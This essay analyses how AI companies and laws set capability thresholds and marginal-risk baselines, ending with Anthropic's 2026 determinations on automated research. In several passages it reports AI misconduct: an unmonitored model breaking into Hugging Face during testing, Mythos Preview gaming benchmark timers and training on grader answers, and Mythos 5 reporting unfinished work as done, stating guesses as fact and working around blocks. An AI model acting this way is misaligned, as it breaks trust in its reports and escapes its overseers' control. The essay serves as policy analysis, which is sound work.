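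The warning level has to be low enough that a new model doesn't go from below it to above the threshold in one release. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and its measured horizon was 2.5 times as long. If the warning level were 8 hours, a model at 7 hours would not trigger it, and a successor that improved by the same factor would be at about 17 hours, already over the threshold. A warning level of 4 hours would leave room for an increase of that size. The company would still need a rule for cases where the further tests are inconclusive, and would again have to choose between the estimate and the upper bound.

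### Uses that need no conversion

A company can use a relative score to decide when to run the full tests, even if the score doesn't show whether a model is dangerous. For example, it could promise to fully test any model that scores more than 3 points above the last model it fully tested. If 3 points is slightly too low, the company runs some unnecessary tests.

The company should compare each new model with the last one it fully tested, not with its latest release. Otherwise five releases in a row could each gain 2 points without triggering the tests, for a total of 10 points, which has recently meant more than two doublings of the time horizon. Both scores should also come from the same calculation, so that any shift in the scale affects them equally. The best models' scores are uncertain by about plus or minus 3 points, so the company should have other triggers too, such as a new training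 method or six months without a full test.

A relative score can also help a company reuse old test results. If an earlier model was clearly below a danger threshold and a new model is weaker at the relevant skill, the new one is probably below it too. However, a new model that is weaker than a dangerous one can still be above the threshold.

The relative score has to measure the skill that the danger depends on. Claude Fable 5.1 scores below GPT-6 Astra on the general index but above it in software engineering. A tester who had cleared GPT-6 Astra of a danger that depends on programming therefore could not use the general index to clear Fable 5.1.

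## What company frameworks and laws compare models with

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic describe their capability thresholds in words, not as ratings, index scores or time horizons. Most compare a model with something, such as a task, the tools available in an earlier year, a past rate of progress or the best current models. The choice of comparison determines whether an unchanged model stays above the threshold as other models improve.

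### Thresholds that describe an ability

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) bases its levels for cyberattacks on what a model can do. A model is at the High level if it removes bottlenecks that limit attackers today, for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". One way to reach the Critical level is to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help. A High model needs strong safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. OpenAI promised to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified those safeguards.

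Better defences could lower a model's level, but a stronger model from another company would not. A network that counts as hardened in 2026 may be an easy target in 2029, and a model that can break into only that kind of network would then fall below the threshold. That seems right, because the model would also have become less dangerous.

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed Astra at the Critical level, the first of the company's models to be put there. OpenAI was already rewriting the framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company said the document, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer fits the systems it is building. One reason was that an unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during testing. OpenAI wasn't monitoring that model because it had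 underestimated what the model could do, and the same mistake can lead a company to misapply even a well-worded threshold.

OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning on models "at Sol capability and above". Sol is one of its earlier models, so this rule uses a frozen reference model.

Anthropic has no cyber threshold, as Anterola and colleagues point out. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy said that the right threshold wasn't yet clear, and version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the category. In April, GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step attack on a simulated company in 2 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI classed it as High and added safeguards. Claude Mythos Preview did better but didn't trigger anything in Anthropic's policy. Anthropic restricted access to it anyway, which shows that a company can be cautious without a threshold, but nobody outside the company could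 have held it to that decision.

Even a threshold that describes an ability can be too vague to apply. Anthropic's higher biological threshold covers models that "significantly help" people make weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic said that many models already give such help on a "very literal reading", but it concluded that Opus 4.7 was below the threshold and said it would probably change the wording. Anthropic may well be right about the risk, but a threshold isn't really fixed if a company can choose between two readings after seeing the test results.

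### Comparisons with the past

A model reaches OpenAI's High level for biology if it gives novices "meaningful" help in making known biological or chemical threats, compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. The baseline excludes chatbots released since then, so a model that crosses this threshold stays above it even if many equally helpful models appear later.

Thresholds for AI research are harder to write because the danger is that progress speeds up. At OpenAI's Critical level, a model either works as a superhuman research scientist or makes AI progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months. OpenAI's example is the improvement from o1 to o3, which would take about 4 weeks at that speed instead of 20.

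Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, a model crosses the threshold if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. Anthropic instead asks whether progress is twice as fast as it would be without significant contributions from AI.

These baselines can give different answers about the same model. Suppose AI progress is now three times as fast as in 2024, and that extra chips and staff would have made it 1.5 times as fast without help from AI.

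| Company | Baseline | Progress relative to baseline | Threshold | Crossed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Speed in 2024 | 3 times | 5 times | No |
| Google DeepMind | Historical rates | About 3 times, if 2024 is typical | "Substantially" faster | Probably |
| Anthropic | Speed today without AI's help | 2 times | 2 times | Just |

OpenAI's baseline year, 2024, is over, so people can at least use records to argue about how fast progress was. But extra chips and staff can also bring the pace closer to the threshold, even if AI does none of the research. If they alone had tripled the pace, AI would need to add a factor of only about 1.7 to reach five times the 2024 pace.

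Anthropic's baseline removes that growth, which makes the result more relevant to the danger of AI improving itself, but nobody can observe the baseline. If the speed without AI's help could be between 1.2 and 2 times that of 2024, the ratio in the example could be anywhere from 2.5 down to 1.5. Anthropic has had to estimate it from an index of model capabilities and from its staff's judgments.

"Historical rates" can include recent history, which is a problem if progress accelerates gradually. If progress speeds up by 30% every year, the increase never looks dramatic compared with the year before, but after six years progress is 4.8 times as fast as at the start. Google DeepMind could fix this by naming the years it means.

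All three speed tests also give a late warning. OpenAI calls its own a "lagging indicator". If "several months" means three, a model would have produced as much progress as 15 months of work at the 2024 speed before anyone could confirm that it had crossed the threshold. OpenAI presumably added the superhuman researcher criterion because testers could in principle detect that ability before progress accelerates.

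### The most advanced models of the day

The European Union's AI Act has a moving reference point. It places extra duties on general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", mainly those with high-impact capabilities, which it defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act also sets a fixed threshold, presuming that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

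Suppose a model, K, is among the best in the world in 2026. Its training took 2 × 10²⁵ operations, it can carry out an entire attack on a hardened network, and it gives novices far more help with biology than the tools of 2021 did. By 2028, K's abilities have not changed, but several other models are much better.

| Threshold | K in 2026 | K in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's High level for cyberattacks | Above | Above, unless defences have improved |
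| OpenAI's High level for biology | Above | Above |
| EU definition of high-impact capabilities | Above | Below |
| EU presumption from training compute | Above | Above, unless the number changes |

K is as useful to an attacker in 2028 as it was in 2026, but it no longer meets the EU's definition. The presumption still covers it, because the amount of computing used to train it can't change. K's developer can argue that K is an exception and poses no systemic risk, and the existence of better competing models would support that argument.

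A new model with K's abilities might also fall outside the presumption, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. If the amount needed halves every year, a company could train a model as capable as K in 2028 with 5 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. The European Commission can change the threshold, but it would have to lower it to cover that model, and a lower threshold would also cover many less capable models that were trained inefficiently.

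A moving definition is defensible in this law. The newest models pose the least familiar risks, and the Act mostly requires their developers to test them, manage risks and report incidents, not to keep them off the market. Regulators with limited staff may also want to concentrate on the most advanced models. But they can't use the definition to judge whether a model is safe to release, and it would stop covering a dangerous ability just as that ability became common.

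### Thresholds in deaths and dollars

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act address catastrophic risks, which they define by harm instead of ability. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Under SB 53, the harm has to come from a single incident.

This definition doesn't change when better models appear. SB 53 excludes risks from information that is already public in similar form from a source other than an AI model of this kind. A company therefore can't excuse its model's instructions for making a weapon by pointing out that a competitor's chatbot gives the same ones.

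However, neither law specifies which test result would correspond to 50 deaths. Large developers have to publish their own frameworks and follow them. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation of a company's own framework. The wording of the company's thresholds therefore matters more in practice than the number of deaths in the statute. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework for SB 53 and the EU's code of practice, and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. If OpenAI loosened a threshold in the Preparedness Framework, it could also weaken what California can enforce.

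Google DeepMind uses harm in its misuse thresholds. A model crosses the cyberattack threshold if it helps attackers enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI. As Anterola and colleagues note, a model could be at OpenAI's High level and still be below this threshold. For example, it might automate attacks on hardened networks, but too few people might use it that way to cause severe harm. Google DeepMind's wording is closer to what society cares about, but the company has to estimate how many people will attempt attacks, which it can't learn from testing the model.

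### When a new model needs new tests

Companies release models too often to repeat every expensive test for each release, so they also need rules for when to test again. These rules usually compare a model with an earlier one.

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required new tests after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which counts better training methods as well as more computing. If a company doubles the computing and makes its methods twice as efficient, effective compute rises fourfold. A 2024 revision kept the factor of four but also required tests once six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had built up, since these can make a model more capable with little extra computing.

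If effective compute grows tenfold a year and a company releases a model every two months, each model has only about 1.5 times the effective compute of its predecessor. A rule that required tests when a model had four times the effective compute of its predecessor would never apply, even though the sixth new model would have ten times the effective compute of the original. Anthropic's 2024 rule compared new models with the last fully assessed model, so in this example it would require tests for the fourth new model, after eight months.

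Releasing models more often makes the step between them smaller. A company that switched from yearly to monthly releases would reduce the typical step from a factor of 10 to a factor of 1.2, even if its progress did not slow. A rule that compares neighbouring releases therefore becomes weaker as releases become more frequent. OpenAI gave more frequent releases as one reason for updating its framework in 2025, which now relies on frequent automated tests, checked by occasional deeper ones. That should work as long as the deeper tests happen on a fixed schedule, and not only when the automated tests show something unusual.

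Rules tied to releases also miss models that a company only uses internally. The model that broke into Hugging Face was one of these.

### Marginal-risk clauses

Some companies also compare a model's risk with that of other companies' models. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published frameworks did this in some form. A framework that includes such a comparison can let a company weaken its safeguards if a competitor has released a similarly capable model with weaker ones.

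These clauses are fairly new. Anthropic's 2023 policy excluded other companies' language models when judging how much risk its own model added. The company would loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless competitor was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, it could loosen them if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Google DeepMind moved partly in the other direction. In February 2025 it said its use of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, but it removed that line in September.

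OpenAI added its clause in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a competitor had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium". To use the clause, OpenAI has to judge that weaker safeguards would "not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the competitor.

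Meta builds its version into the threshold, which covers a model only if it would "uniquely enable" an attack. Suppose two companies are each about to release a model that makes the same attack possible. Each can correctly say that the attack would be possible without its model, so neither model uniquely enables it. Yet the attack would not be possible if both companies held back.

#### The case for comparing with competitors

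Suppose 1,000 criminals want help breaking into networks, and 950 of them would be just as happy with a free model that is already available. A company that withholds an equally good model stops at most 50 of them. It also denies the model to legitimate users, including the people who defend those networks. If the safeguards are expensive, the company may also lose customers to a less careful competitor. It would be hard to argue that the company should accept these drawbacks for almost no gain in safety.

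The argument depends on the two models being interchangeable, and Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can establish this. A company would have to find out what its competitor's model can do, when it often struggles to determine what its own can do. It would also have to judge safeguards that the competitor may be keeping secret. A mistake about either could give the company a reason to relax its precautions when it shouldn't.

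Some harms also grow with the number of users. If the careless competitor has 1 million users and a company with 100 million users adopts the same weak safeguards, the number of exposed people rises to as many as 101 million. Bad medical advice would probably increase about as much, even though the technology was already available. Two models with different strengths can also be more dangerous together than either is alone.

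Williams and colleagues mention a principle from European transport regulation that a new system must be at least as safe overall as existing ones. This baseline also moves, and it works well because trains get safer and each improvement raises the standard for the next one. In AI, the baseline models are becoming more capable and often more dangerous, so the same kind of comparison lowers the standard over time.

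#### How total risk can rise unnoticed

Alaga and Chen (2025) develop this objection in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI, such as one with only 2023 technology. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. They found that developers are inconsistent about which they use.

Suppose a company may release a model only if it raises novices' chance of making a dangerous pathogen by less than 1.5 percentage points.

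| | Chance of success | Added to pre-AI baseline | Added to post-AI baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1% | – | – |
| First model | 2% | 1 point | 1 point |
| Second model | 3% | 2 points | 1 point |
| Third model | 4% | 3 points | 1 point |

The rule stops the second model if the baseline is pre-AI. With a post-AI baseline, it allows all three and would allow a hundredth model, even though the chance of success has already quadrupled. This happens without any company breaking the rule or hiding anything.

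Alaga and Chen recommend the simplest remedy, which is for companies to state which baseline they use. They also want more openness about the factors that affect risk, and preparations to reduce total risk before it becomes unacceptable. Companies could also report both columns of the table, so that readers can see how much one release changes (the post-AI figure) and how much has changed since before AI (the pre-AI figure).

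The increase should also be measured in absolute terms. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives the example that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. It also warns against counting competitors' expected models in the comparison. Otherwise, each company could excuse being reckless first by assuming that the others will be.

Another remedy would limit how much risk can rise in a given period, instead of with each model. *Marginal Risk is BS* points out that a developer can make every increase look small by splitting the same progress into smaller steps, and that the total also grows with the number of developers. If ten companies each raised the risk by 1% a month, the total would more than triple in a year. A combined limit of, say, 10% a year would prevent this. But somebody would have to measure the total risk and divide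 the allowance between competitors, and no regulator does that now.

### A common threshold based on expected harm

Because companies' thresholds differ so much, Anterola and colleagues proposed common minimum ones in July 2026. Companies could set stricter thresholds but not looser ones. For AI research, they suggest a test of whether progress is at least five times as fast as the trend. For cyberattacks and biology they start from the expected-harm formula and calculate

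additional harm = expected harm with AI − expected harm without AI,

added up over every kind of attack. The calculation follows *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which estimates the baseline from past incidents and expert judgment as if nobody had language models. It is therefore a pre-AI baseline, and new models can't move it.

They then multiply the result by a factor for how the company releases the model. General access through the company's servers counts as 1. Access for vetted customers counts as less than 1, and publishing the model's files can count as more than 1, because users can then remove its safeguards. Whether a model is acceptable can therefore depend on how it is released, which a threshold based only on ability can't account for.

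#### Cyberattacks

The estimate for cyberattacks starts from about $500 billion of damage a year worldwide, although the true figure could plausibly be from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Anterola and colleagues estimate that general access to a model like Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year. To bring that down to $1 billion, the amount in the state laws, safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% (1 / 67.9) of what general access allows.

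The researchers acknowledge that most of the inputs are their own guesses, and they compare a yearly total with a legal limit for single incidents. They also leave out the help that AI gives defenders. That help is probably greatest against simple attacks such as deceptive emails, which account for about $49.7 billion of the added damage. Even if defenders' AI prevented all of that damage, about $18.3 billion would remain. The exact exposure limit means little, but the conclusion that unrestricted access would add more than $1 billion of damage a year seems fairly robust to the omission of defenders' AI.

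The threshold they propose uses the model's success rate, not these dollar figures. A model would need stronger safeguards once it completes the whole 32-step attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, with a fixed computing budget and a number of attempts chosen beforehand. Fixing the budget matters because models succeed more often when they can generate more text, and the improvement shows no sign of levelling off. The researchers chose zero because no model had completed the attack before 2026 and any other success rate would be harder to defend.

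To avoid relying on one lucky attempt, they require the lower end of the confidence interval to be above zero. But with the interval they chose, any single success meets this requirement. One success in ten attempts, for example, gives an interval from 0.3% to 45%, so the rule adds no protection against luck. Requiring the lower end to be above 1% would protect against it, because a model would then need at least two successes in ten attempts.

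The number of attempts matters even more. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all ten attempts, but only an 8% chance of failing all fifty.

Still, the proposal is workable because governments already run this test, it covers most of an attack, and outsiders can check the result. It would have applied to both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview. Since then, GPT-6 Astra has solved a much harder range, so the leading models are now well past the lowest threshold. Anterola and colleagues also propose higher thresholds for finding unknown weaknesses and for breaking into hardened targets without help. Decisions about the newest models now depend on those.

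#### Biology

The wording of thresholds is less of an obstacle for biology, because the lower thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all describe roughly the same model, one that helps people with modest training or resources make known weapons. Experts can estimate a novice's chance of success at each stage, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that there is almost no evidence to check those estimates against. Researchers estimating cybercrime, by contrast, can check their estimates against records of real attacks.

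The 32-step attack also has no biological equivalent. Question sets cover only some stages, and Anthropic's trials with human participants stop at laboratory work.

A biological attack can fail at any of several stages. A model may be excellent at explaining the science while an attacker still can't obtain the materials, stabilise the pathogen or spread it. But attackers may have several ways past an obstacle, as they do when breaking into a network, so an estimate based on a single route would underestimate the likelihood of an attack. The obstacles are also weakening as AI tools begin to design proteins and guide people through laboratory work.

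Anterola and colleagues therefore describe a biological threshold for later use. It would require evidence that a model substantially raises an attacker's chance of success, for example by doubling it, mainly by helping with the physical and practical stages that now hold attackers back. Better answers to textbook questions wouldn't be enough. The threshold covers attacks that could kill very large numbers of people, because the companies' own thresholds do. An attack that killed 100 people would be far too small to count, although that is twice the limit in California's law.

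## A rate-of-progress threshold in use: Anthropic's 2026 determinations

Between April and September 2026, Anthropic applied its threshold for automated AI research to new models including Claude Mythos Preview, Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. A model can cross this threshold by replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or by dramatically speeding up AI progress, for example by doubling its rate. Anthropic concluded that none of these four models had crossed it.

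The threshold is meant to guard against a feedback loop in which AI builds better AI. In its April system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it wanted the threshold to apply in the early stages of such a loop, and that it would count only acceleration that AI causes.

### Research tasks that became too easy

Anthropic had previously used a set of automated research tasks as rule-out tests, because a model that failed them probably couldn't do much to accelerate research. It had translated the scores into hours of human work. In one task, a model has to make a small program run faster on a chip. A 4-fold speed-up counts as one hour, 200-fold as 8 hours and 300-fold as 40 hours.

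| Task | Mark | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a small program | 300× (40 hours) | 399× | 431× | 449× |
| Forecasting (squared error, lower is better) | Below 5.3 (40 hours) | 4.55 | 4.51 | 5.68 |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 4× (4–8 hours) | 61× | 70× | 69× |
| Training a controller for a four-legged robot | 12 points (4 hours) | 31 | 30 | 31 |
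| Writing a compiler (share of complex tests passed) | 90% (40 hours) | 77% | 85% | 81% |

By April, Mythos Preview had passed all the 4-hour and 8-hour marks and two of the three 40-hour marks. Anthropic published the results but didn't use them in its decision. In July, Anthropic added a harder version of the language-model task, which starts from code that people have already optimised. The mark was again a 4-fold speed-up, but Mythos 5 achieved an 8.4-fold speed-up and Opus 5 a 14.2-fold one, so the harder version was already too easy when Anthropic introduced it. Anthropic didn't run the tasks for Mythos 5.1 in September.

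Even the remaining failures were weak evidence about how much a model could speed up research. Opus 5 missed the forecasting mark that two earlier models had passed, but it beat Mythos 5 on three other tasks, so the forecasting result is a poor reason to conclude that Opus 5 was less able to speed up research.

The scores also depended on things other than the models. In June, Anthropic found that earlier runs of the language-model task had used several types of processor, which affected the measured speed-ups. When it repeated the task on fixed hardware, Claude Opus 4.7's score rose from 35 to 51. Both scores were far above 4, so the decision didn't change, but the difference could easily have mattered for a model scoring near 4. Mythos Preview had also found two new ways to cheat. It moved work out of the part of the program that the test timed, and it trained its forecasting model on the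 answers that the grader would use. Anthropic excluded those attempts.

Outside testers gave Mythos Preview the harder task of rediscovering five insights from an unpublished machine learning project. It found four, and Claude Opus 4.6 found two. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need between several days and a week to find and test the same four. They warned that the task suited AI unusually well, because a model could check its results quickly.

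### How the slope ratio works

With most of its research tasks saturated, Anthropic began to measure the speed of progress directly. It uses the Anthropic ECI (AECI), its version of Epoch's index that combines results from about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Few models and benchmarks link the internal and public data, so AECI scores aren't comparable with Epoch's.

Anthropic plots only the models that set a new record, and uses each model's best configuration. It then chooses a breakpoint, fits one straight line to the scores before it and another to the scores after it, and calculates

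slope ratio = slope of the later line / slope of the earlier line.

Suppose record-setting models score 130 at the start, 136 after 6 months, 142 after 12 and 145 after 15. Progress is a steady 12 points a year. Then a model scores 157 after 18 months. If we simply draw each line between its first and last points, the ratio depends heavily on the breakpoint:

| Breakpoint | Points a year before | Points a year after | Slope ratio |
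|---|---|---|---|
| Month 6 | 12 | 21 | 1.75 |
| Month 12 | 12 | 30 | 2.5 |
| Month 15 | 12 | 48 | 4 |

All three ratios come from the same jump by one model. The later the breakpoint, the fewer months the jump is spread over.

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used each of the three previous record-setting models as the breakpoint and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3. It also tried leaving out groups of benchmarks, and recalculated the index as of each past release to check whether every new model had looked like a break at the time. It concluded that progress had accelerated, but the estimated size of the acceleration varied significantly with the method. Few benchmarks were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview well, and Anthropic was most uncertain about which benchmarks to include.

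The published error bars may also be too narrow. Anthropic recalculates the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, and reports the range that contains 95% of the results. Any two of these subsets share most of their benchmarks, so their results are similar. For a simple average, this method gives half the usual standard error. Unless Anthropic corrects for this, the true intervals could be about twice as wide.

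### Did AI cause the acceleration?

Most of the ratios were consistent with a doubling, so the decision depended on whether AI had caused it. Anthropic gave four reasons for thinking it had not.

Anthropic's most direct evidence came from interviews with the people behind the advances it could identify, who had made them without much help from AI. The models available to them had been weaker than Mythos Preview. This is the right kind of evidence, but Anthropic said it was the hardest to make public because the research was sensitive. It gave external reviewers some additional detail.

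Anthropic also argued that the slope measures only past progress. Any AI help in building Mythos Preview came from earlier models, and nobody had yet seen what Mythos Preview would contribute to its successors. This is true but not very reassuring, because if earlier models had doubled the pace, they would already have crossed the threshold, and a stronger model would presumably be above it too.

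The third reason was that progress speeds up by a smaller factor than researchers' productivity, because research also needs computing power to test ideas at scale. In a survey, technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about 4 times as productive as with no AI (geometric mean). Anthropic estimated that overall progress had sped up by a factor of less than 2, and that reaching 2 would take roughly ten times as much productivity uplift.

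We can work out what this implies if progress rises as a fixed power of productivity:

speed-up = productivity^*e*.

If doubling progress takes a 40-fold rise in productivity, *e* is about 0.19, and a 4-fold rise speeds up progress by a factor of only 1.3. If *e* were 0.5, the same 4-fold rise would double progress, which is Anthropic's threshold. Whether a 4-fold rise meets the threshold therefore depends on *e*, which is very hard to measure. The survey figure is also uncertain, and METR later suspected that staff had overestimated their gains.

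Lifland and colleagues cite a METR estimate that puts AI's contribution higher, with Anthropic's pace doubling mostly because of AI. If AI accounts for more than half of that doubling on a logarithmic scale, AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of 1.4 to 2, which is below the threshold but not far below it.

Finally, Anthropic had looked into early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions by itself. The contributions were real but smaller than they had first seemed, and in some cases the model had reliably carried out a person's idea. Anthropic acknowledged that it had mostly checked positive claims, so it would have missed any contribution that nobody had noticed or credited to the model.

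### Daily use as the main evidence

Anthropic said that the most important factor in the decision, ahead of these four reasons, was its staff's daily use of Mythos Preview, which didn't seem close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer made this judgment after talking to employees and observing their work. Anthropic admitted that the basis for this judgment was "inherently difficult" to show to others, and said that it was less confident than for any earlier model.

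Anthropic published some of the evidence. Of 18 staff in a separate survey, one thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought there was a 50% chance that it could after three months of work on the surrounding software. In one example of the model's failings, it finished optimising a program, then ran about 160 more experiments, mostly on identical code, to get a favourable measurement by chance. It recorded an outlier as a new best result.

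In June, Anthropic examined 886 everyday uses of Mythos 5. In 41 of them, the model stated an unverified guess as fact, in 16 it reported unfinished or unchecked work as done, and in 9 it worked around a block instead of stopping. After one software release, it reported no problems because it had searched for only one type of error. It later undercounted the errors by a factor of 20.

These examples are good evidence that Mythos 5 could not run Anthropic's research by itself, but much weaker evidence about how much it speeds that research up. A model that makes a serious mistake in one session out of twenty could still save researchers a great deal of time, and Anthropic didn't report how often its human engineers make similar mistakes. Anthropic argued in April that a model that can't replace many senior researchers is unlikely to double the rate of progress, unless it has an extreme and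 obvious strength in some core area. This seems plausible as an argument about how research works, but it isn't a measurement.

Anthropic then published less detailed evidence. Its July decision on Opus 5 included no detailed examples. In September, it described Mythos 5.1's weaknesses only in general terms and said they were more modest than those of some earlier models.

METR had already criticised Anthropic's reasoning about an earlier model. Anthropic's February Risk Report, a periodic assessment of all its models, called the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research "very low". METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report in May and wrote a second review to cover the changes it expected Anthropic to make. In the second, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR still did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion.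 METR had seen non-public material, so a lack of access alone does not explain its criticism.

### Three scores near 162

Anthropic based its decisions about Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 partly on the AECI, which it used to check for further acceleration. The scores at release were almost the same.

| Model | Score at release | 95% interval | Benchmarks | Score in September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
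| Mythos 5 (June) | 161.3 | 157.3–165.4 | 67 | 159.46 |
| Opus 5 (July) | 162.1 | 158.0–167.3 | 40 | 160.73 |
| Mythos 5.1 (September) | 161.98 | 158.20–169.00 | 46 | 161.98 |

Anthropic recalculates the whole index each time it adds models or results, so a model's score can change after release. The September calculation lowered Mythos 5 by 1.8 points and Opus 5 by 1.4, which put Mythos 5.1 ahead of both. Comparing only the scores at release would make it look as if Anthropic's models had improved until July and then got slightly worse.

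Anthropic discloses this drift in each card and correctly says that the shifts are well within its error bars. Some of the change came from better data. For example, the number of benchmarks for Mythos 5 rose from 67 to 97 between June and September. Still, 1.8 points is about six weeks of progress at the rate before Mythos Preview, so it is large compared with the differences between neighbouring releases.

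Even within the September calculation, Mythos 5.1's lead isn't good evidence of progress, because the intervals overlap almost completely. In July, Anthropic called Opus 5 and Mythos 5 "statistically indistinguishable". But overlapping intervals don't prove that two models are equal, since errors in shared benchmarks can move both scores in the same direction. Anthropic could give a better comparison by reporting how often one model scored higher than the other in its 100 recalculations.

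The rule about using only record-setting models is also hard to apply when scores are this close. Opus 5 had the highest score Anthropic had ever measured, but Anthropic left it out of the slope calculation because it judged that the model did not advance the frontier. In September, Anthropic called Opus 5 its "previous frontier". Leaving it out probably didn't hide any acceleration, because a gain of 0.8 points in 45 days is slower than the old trend. But anyone applying such a rule should decide beforehand how large a lead counts as a record.

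### A stronger model with nearly the same score

In August, Anthropic published a new Risk Report. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company saw signs that its models' ability to do automated research was accelerating, and that it did not plan to release an internal model called Model 2. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but was less confident than before.

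The report included results from CoBench, Anthropic's new test of real research and engineering problems. The model gets Anthropic's code, logs and internal messages as they stood on a past date, and must find the cause of a fault that engineers later solved. Another model grades its answer against the cause the engineers found. Anthropic thinks that a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, so a lower score would be grounds for ruling out replacement.

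According to the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Model 2 was only about 1.5 AECI points ahead of Mythos 5, which is about a month of progress at the pre-Mythos Preview rate. But it scored 62.8% on the test of replacing researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for the older Mythos Preview. thezvi suggests that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work and didn't give it many general skills.

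If so, the AECI could miss a large gain in AI research, just as Epoch's general index could miss one in cyberattacks. CoBench measures something closer to the danger, although finding the cause of a fault is only part of research and engineering. Small differences in CoBench scores can also be misleading. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Opus 5, but Anthropic's staff found it somewhat more useful for this kind of work. Anthropic suggested that Mythos 5.1 might have scored lower because it ran shorter investigations.

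METR's tests of Mythos 5.1 also had mixed results. The model did particularly well at speeding up the training of a small language model, which METR considered consistent with an above-trend gain in some skills used in AI research. It was still below expert level on an open-ended research task and on judging philosophical arguments. METR thought the model probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks, because such work depends on judgment and feedback is often slow or expensive to get.

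### Which trend should later models be compared with?

Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 all scored above the line Anthropic had fitted to models before Mythos Preview, by about as much as Mythos Preview had. In September, Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview was a "one-time event" that raised the whole line without making it steeper.

In the invented example, the model at month 18 was 9 points above the old line. If its successors keep gaining 12 points a year, they will stay 9 points above it. The slope ratio from month 15 will fall from 4 to 2 by month 24 and to about 1.4 by month 39, because the same 9-point jump is spread over more time. If progress has accelerated, the models will instead keep moving further above the line.

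A doubled rate of progress takes a while to distinguish from the old rate. Anterola and colleagues put the earlier trend at 16.4 AECI points a year. Mythos 5 came out 63 days after Mythos Preview, so the expected gain was 2.8 points at the old rate and 5.7 at double that rate. The measured gain was 2.4, but the error bars on each score were about 4 points either way. In June, Anthropic called the result inconsistent with compounding acceleration, which was too strong a conclusion from so small a difference.

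By September the evidence was better. The gain from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 in the June calculation and the gain from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 in the September one total 4.9 points in 147 days. At the old rate, the gain would have been 6.6 points, and at double that rate, 13.2. The errors are still large, but a continued doubling now looks unlikely, at least for the general abilities of the models Anthropic has released.

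A company can get into the habit of calling jumps one-time events, though. If a jump of 9 extra points came every year in the example, the long-run rate would be 21 points a year instead of 12. A company that drew a new trend line after each jump would always find its latest models on trend.

A steady trend also doesn't show that AI contributes little. Anthropic said in April that if it detected no acceleration, it could be reasonably sure there was no AI-driven acceleration. But by August it thought its use of recent models had been a key factor in *maintaining* the current rate of progress. Suppose progress would have slowed from 16 points a year to 8 without AI, because the easiest discoveries had already been made. If AI kept it at 16, AI would be doubling the pace even though the trend hadn't changed. Anthropic therefore can't rule out an AI-caused doubling from the AECI alone. It also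 needs an estimate of how fast its researchers would progress without the models, and much of its internal evidence on this is confidential.

### The fivefold test

Anterola and colleagues propose a simpler test that outsiders could check. The test is to choose a measure of AI progress, establish a baseline trend, and determine whether a new model exceeds that trend by a large enough factor. They would keep the baseline fixed so that a company's recent acceleration doesn't become part of the standard for judging its next model. They set the threshold at 5 times the baseline, and argue that this covers the wording of OpenAI's, Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's thresholds.

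They apply the test to Anthropic's index. A rise from 145 to 161 points in 134 days is

(161 − 145) / 134 × 365 = 43.6 points a year.

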